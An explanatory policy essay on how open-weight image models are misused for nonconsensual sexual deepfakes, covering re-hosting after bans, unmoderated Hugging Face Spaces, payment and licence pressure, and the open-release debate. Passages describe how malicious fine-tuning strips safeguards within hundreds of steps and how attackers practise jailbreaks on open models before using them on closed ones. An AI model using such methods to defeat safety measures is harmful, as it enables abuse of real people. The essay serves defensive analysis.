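In May 2025 Civitai banned models made to imitate real people. It cited pressure from payment processors and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. The site then deleted at least 50,000 models, according to an analysis of its contents by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich.

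Civitai had given uploaders a short time before deleting the models, and users organised on the chat service Discord to save copies. By July, more than 5,000 of the banned models were on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The copies had names such as "LORA" and "Test model", so nobody could find them by searching for a celebrity's name. A separate website let people enter a model's old name or address and get a link to the copy.

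About a tenth of the deleted models were still available two months later. The real share was probably higher, because this figure includes only the copies a reporter found on one site.

Hugging Face was slow to act even after journalists sent it a list of models. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company removed some of them but left others up and did not ban the most prolific uploaders. A spokesperson asked people to report anything that broke the rules.

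Models removed from one site can remain available on another. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight hosting sites for image models that their creators advertised for harmful purposes. They identified 23,947 by the end of May 2026, most of them for sexual content or protected characters and 935 for imitating real people. One site, CivArchive, listed 8,318 of them. Civitai had removed 997 of those (12%), but people could still get them through CivArchive, which publishes no content rules.

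Wang and colleagues also describe a sudden migration to CivArchive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its safety rules. CivArchive lists models copied from other sites, so this may have been a bulk import by the archive rather than thousands of creators deciding to move. The number of new harmful models on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

Copies are hard to eliminate because every site has to succeed. If a model has *n* copies, and each site removes its copy with probability *q*, then:

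chance that at least one copy survives = 1 − *q*ⁿ

With ten copies of a model and a 90% chance of removing each, the chance that at least one remains is 65%. Anyone can then upload that copy again.

Hosting sites could still do much better. The archive relied on 3,820 files on Hugging Face from only 424 accounts, so the site could have removed a large part of it by investigating a few hundred accounts. Wang and colleagues suggest that sites share the digital fingerprints of banned files. This would catch exact copies, but even a small change to a file gives it a new fingerprint. Researchers are developing tests that compare two models' weights to see whether one derives from the other, which might catch altered copies too.

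None of these counts shows whether the ban reduced the number of fake images people made. It probably stopped some casual users who didn't know about the archive. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines a similar disruption, the closure of MrDeepfakes, a notorious site for sexual deepfakes, shortly after the passage of the US Take It Down Act became effectively certain. On three other forums, sharing of sexual deepfakes and requests for them then rose compared with other kinds of pornography. The rise may only reflect users moving from MrDeepfakes, so it doesn't prove that the total increased, but it suggests that many of them didn't stop.

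### Apps, payment companies and licences

Many people who misuse an open-weight model use it through an app or website where someone else runs it, rather than downloading it. That operator can keep logs, filter requests and ban users.

Hugging Face hosts many such apps, which it calls Spaces. In *Unmoderated by Design*, an investigation for AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) used a language model to examine the code of popular Spaces. Only 3% of these Spaces checked the images they produced, and none checked the prompts or photographs that users submitted. The researchers also gave an AI-generated picture of a woman to nine models behind leading image-editing Spaces, and seven undressed her in response to one plain request.

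To learn what users wanted, the researchers put up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests, 73% of them sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise someone in a picture, and 6.7% targeted a child. The researchers could not tell how many of the people were real. Spaces that returned only errors may have attracted an unusual mix of users, but they did not advertise sexual content.

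Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards but said it could not technically filter prompts or scan outputs across its whole platform. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Hassan asked the company to explain this. France's children's commissioner referred the matter to the European Commission and French authorities (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*).

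On 5 August, an update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) web page described a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can make such images. Testing each app is much easier than scanning every request. Even if Hugging Face is right that scanning every request is impractical, it could still use tests like this to find the worst apps. The EU's new ban on tools that undress people also gives app operators a reason to add safeguards.

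App stores and social media companies can also make these tools harder to find, but many remain easy to reach. beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* (2026) reports that researchers found 109 of 155 face-swapping apps in the two stores could make nude deepfakes. OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse* (2026) cites a finding that YouTube and X directed more than 5.7 million users to undressing apps in about four months.

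Payment companies have had more success in getting hosting sites to change their rules. Their pressure led Civitai and another model-sharing site, Tensor.Art, to restrict models of celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Tensor.Art restricted pornographic content at the same time, including material that involved no real person. A payment company that wants to avoid a scandal has little reason to distinguish such material from models of celebrities. Its pressure also does little to stop people who share models for free. Hawkins and colleagues found that users had tipped the makers of Civitai's celebrity models only about $1,500 in total, so money probably didn't motivate most of them.

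Licence terms work in a similar way. Stability AI, which develops Stable Diffusion, prohibited the use of its models for sexually explicit material from 31 July 2025. Civitai responded by removing Stability AI's core models from its online image generator, according to Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025). A business with a public website has to take such terms seriously, but people with a copy on their own laptops can ignore them, and the developer is unlikely to identify them.

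Victims may put more pressure on developers by suing them. Stability AI is a defendant in a class action by people who say AI tools were used to make sexual images of them as children (Huo, 2026, *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*). If the plaintiffs win, developers will have a stronger financial reason to add safeguards before release.

### Later versions and safeguards that resist removal

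A corrected version helps when the people running the model want the correction. A school that offers pupils an image tool will probably install a version that refuses to make nudes, but someone who wants nudes will keep the old one. Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022, but people were still downloading it more than 3 million times a month when Hawkins and colleagues did their study. Wang and colleagues found 4,812 harmful models built on the first two generations of Stable Diffusion.

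People switch to a new model when it makes better pictures. Flux appeared in August 2024, and by December, 44% of the Flux LoRAs in the Civitai sample imitated real people. A developer could therefore attract some offenders to a safer model by improving its pictures, but this would help only if they couldn't easily remove its safeguards.

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that still work after someone fine-tunes the model. One method simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the attack works less well. Other methods are meant to make the model unlearn dangerous knowledge so that further training can't easily restore it.

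None of these methods is strong enough yet. Their inventors often report that a model withstood thousands of examples of hostile training. When other researchers attack the same methods, even the best resist for only several hundred steps (adjustments of the model's parameters), according to Casper and colleagues. Methods that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeats the figure of several hundred steps and calls for better methods.

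Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked better, because the model never learns it. Some models trained this way have resisted thousands of steps of further training. In one project, the filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. But an attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering seems to work better for a whole scientific field than for simple behaviour such as toxic language.

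Even thousands of training steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacker also needs suitable training material, which may be the harder part for biological weapons, but celebrity photographs are easy to find. As with unlearning, a user can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. Above all, a developer has to filter the data before training, so filtering can't correct a model that people have already downloaded.

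### How open-weight models limit fixes to hosted ones

If a hosted service bans someone or refuses their request, they can use an open-weight model instead. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the strongest hosted ones. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* put the gap at less than a year and found that it had narrowed over time.

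The gap limits how long a fix to a hosted model can keep an ability away from determined offenders:

months of protection = months until an open-weight model has the ability − months until the fix

Suppose a hosted model gains a dangerous ability in January, its developer blocks the misuse in May, and an open-weight model gains the same ability in October. The fix provides five months of protection, but it would have provided none if the open-weight model had caught up by May. For a particular kind of misuse, the gap between hosted and open-weight models may be longer or shorter than the average.

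A fix can still be useful afterwards. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, and many offenders will use whatever is easiest. If they rent the hardware, the cloud company may notice them. The months of protection can also be valuable, for example if software companies use that time to repair the flaws that a hosted model can find.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may also use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed models. They can practise on the open-weight model without limits or monitoring, and the closed model's developer may know nothing until they use the finished jailbreak on its model.

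### The dispute over irreversible release

Critics of open release argue that a developer should test a model more strictly if it can't take the model back. Testing whether the model refuses harmful requests isn't enough, because users can remove the refusals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* therefore calls for tests of what a model can do after malicious fine-tuning. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running such a test before release.

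Defenders reply that openness has safety benefits too. Outsiders can examine an open-weight model in ways that a hosted service doesn't allow, and the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study a model nearly as capable as the best of its time. Open release also keeps a few companies from controlling who may use AI and for what. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which proposes a middle course, notes that even heavily protected closed models can be jailbroken, but it still recommends that developers build safeguards into open-weight models.

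The argument that open release lets more people find and fix flaws is stronger for ordinary software than for model misuse. Computer owners want to install security fixes because the fixes protect them, but someone who uses a model to make fake nudes does not want a fix that stops them. Outside researchers can still improve the next model and publish fixes that honest deployers can use.

Defenders also want people to judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists. If a library book and an older model already give the same instructions, withholding a new model achieves little and deprives honest users of it. NIST takes this approach in AI 800-1, noting that criminals may already have better tools and that controls on physical materials may do more to prevent a weapon than controls on a model.

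Marginal risk is a sensible test, but the result depends on the baseline. If every developer compares its model only with the previous release, small increases can add up. Ten releases that each made an attack 10% easier than the one before would together make it about 2.6 times as easy. Using a fixed baseline, such as what someone could do without any AI model, would show the total increase.

Flux shows why developers should also consider quality and convenience when they assess a model's risks. People could already make deepfakes with Stable Diffusion, so developers who checked only for new capabilities might have found little added risk in Flux. Yet uploads to Civitai of models for generating images of celebrities jumped in the month Flux appeared. The timing doesn't prove that Flux caused the rise, and some of those models would have existed anyway, but a better and easier tool probably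 increased the misuse.

Defenders and critics of releasing weights could agree to test a model by fine-tuning it for harm and comparing what it can then do with what people can already do without it. They would still disagree about who should bear the burden of proof when the test is inconclusive. For most uses, the defenders' position seems reasonable, because the benefits are broad and the likely harm is limited. For help with biological weapons, the critics have the better argument, because a developer can release a model later if it waits but can't undo a release that came too early.

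Casper and colleagues describe a compromise called staged release, in which the developer first offers limited access and watches for unexpected uses. If people misuse the model at this stage, the developer can still ban them, change the safeguards or decide not to publish the weights. But the developer won't see what people would do with the weights unless it also lets some of them fine-tune the model on its servers.
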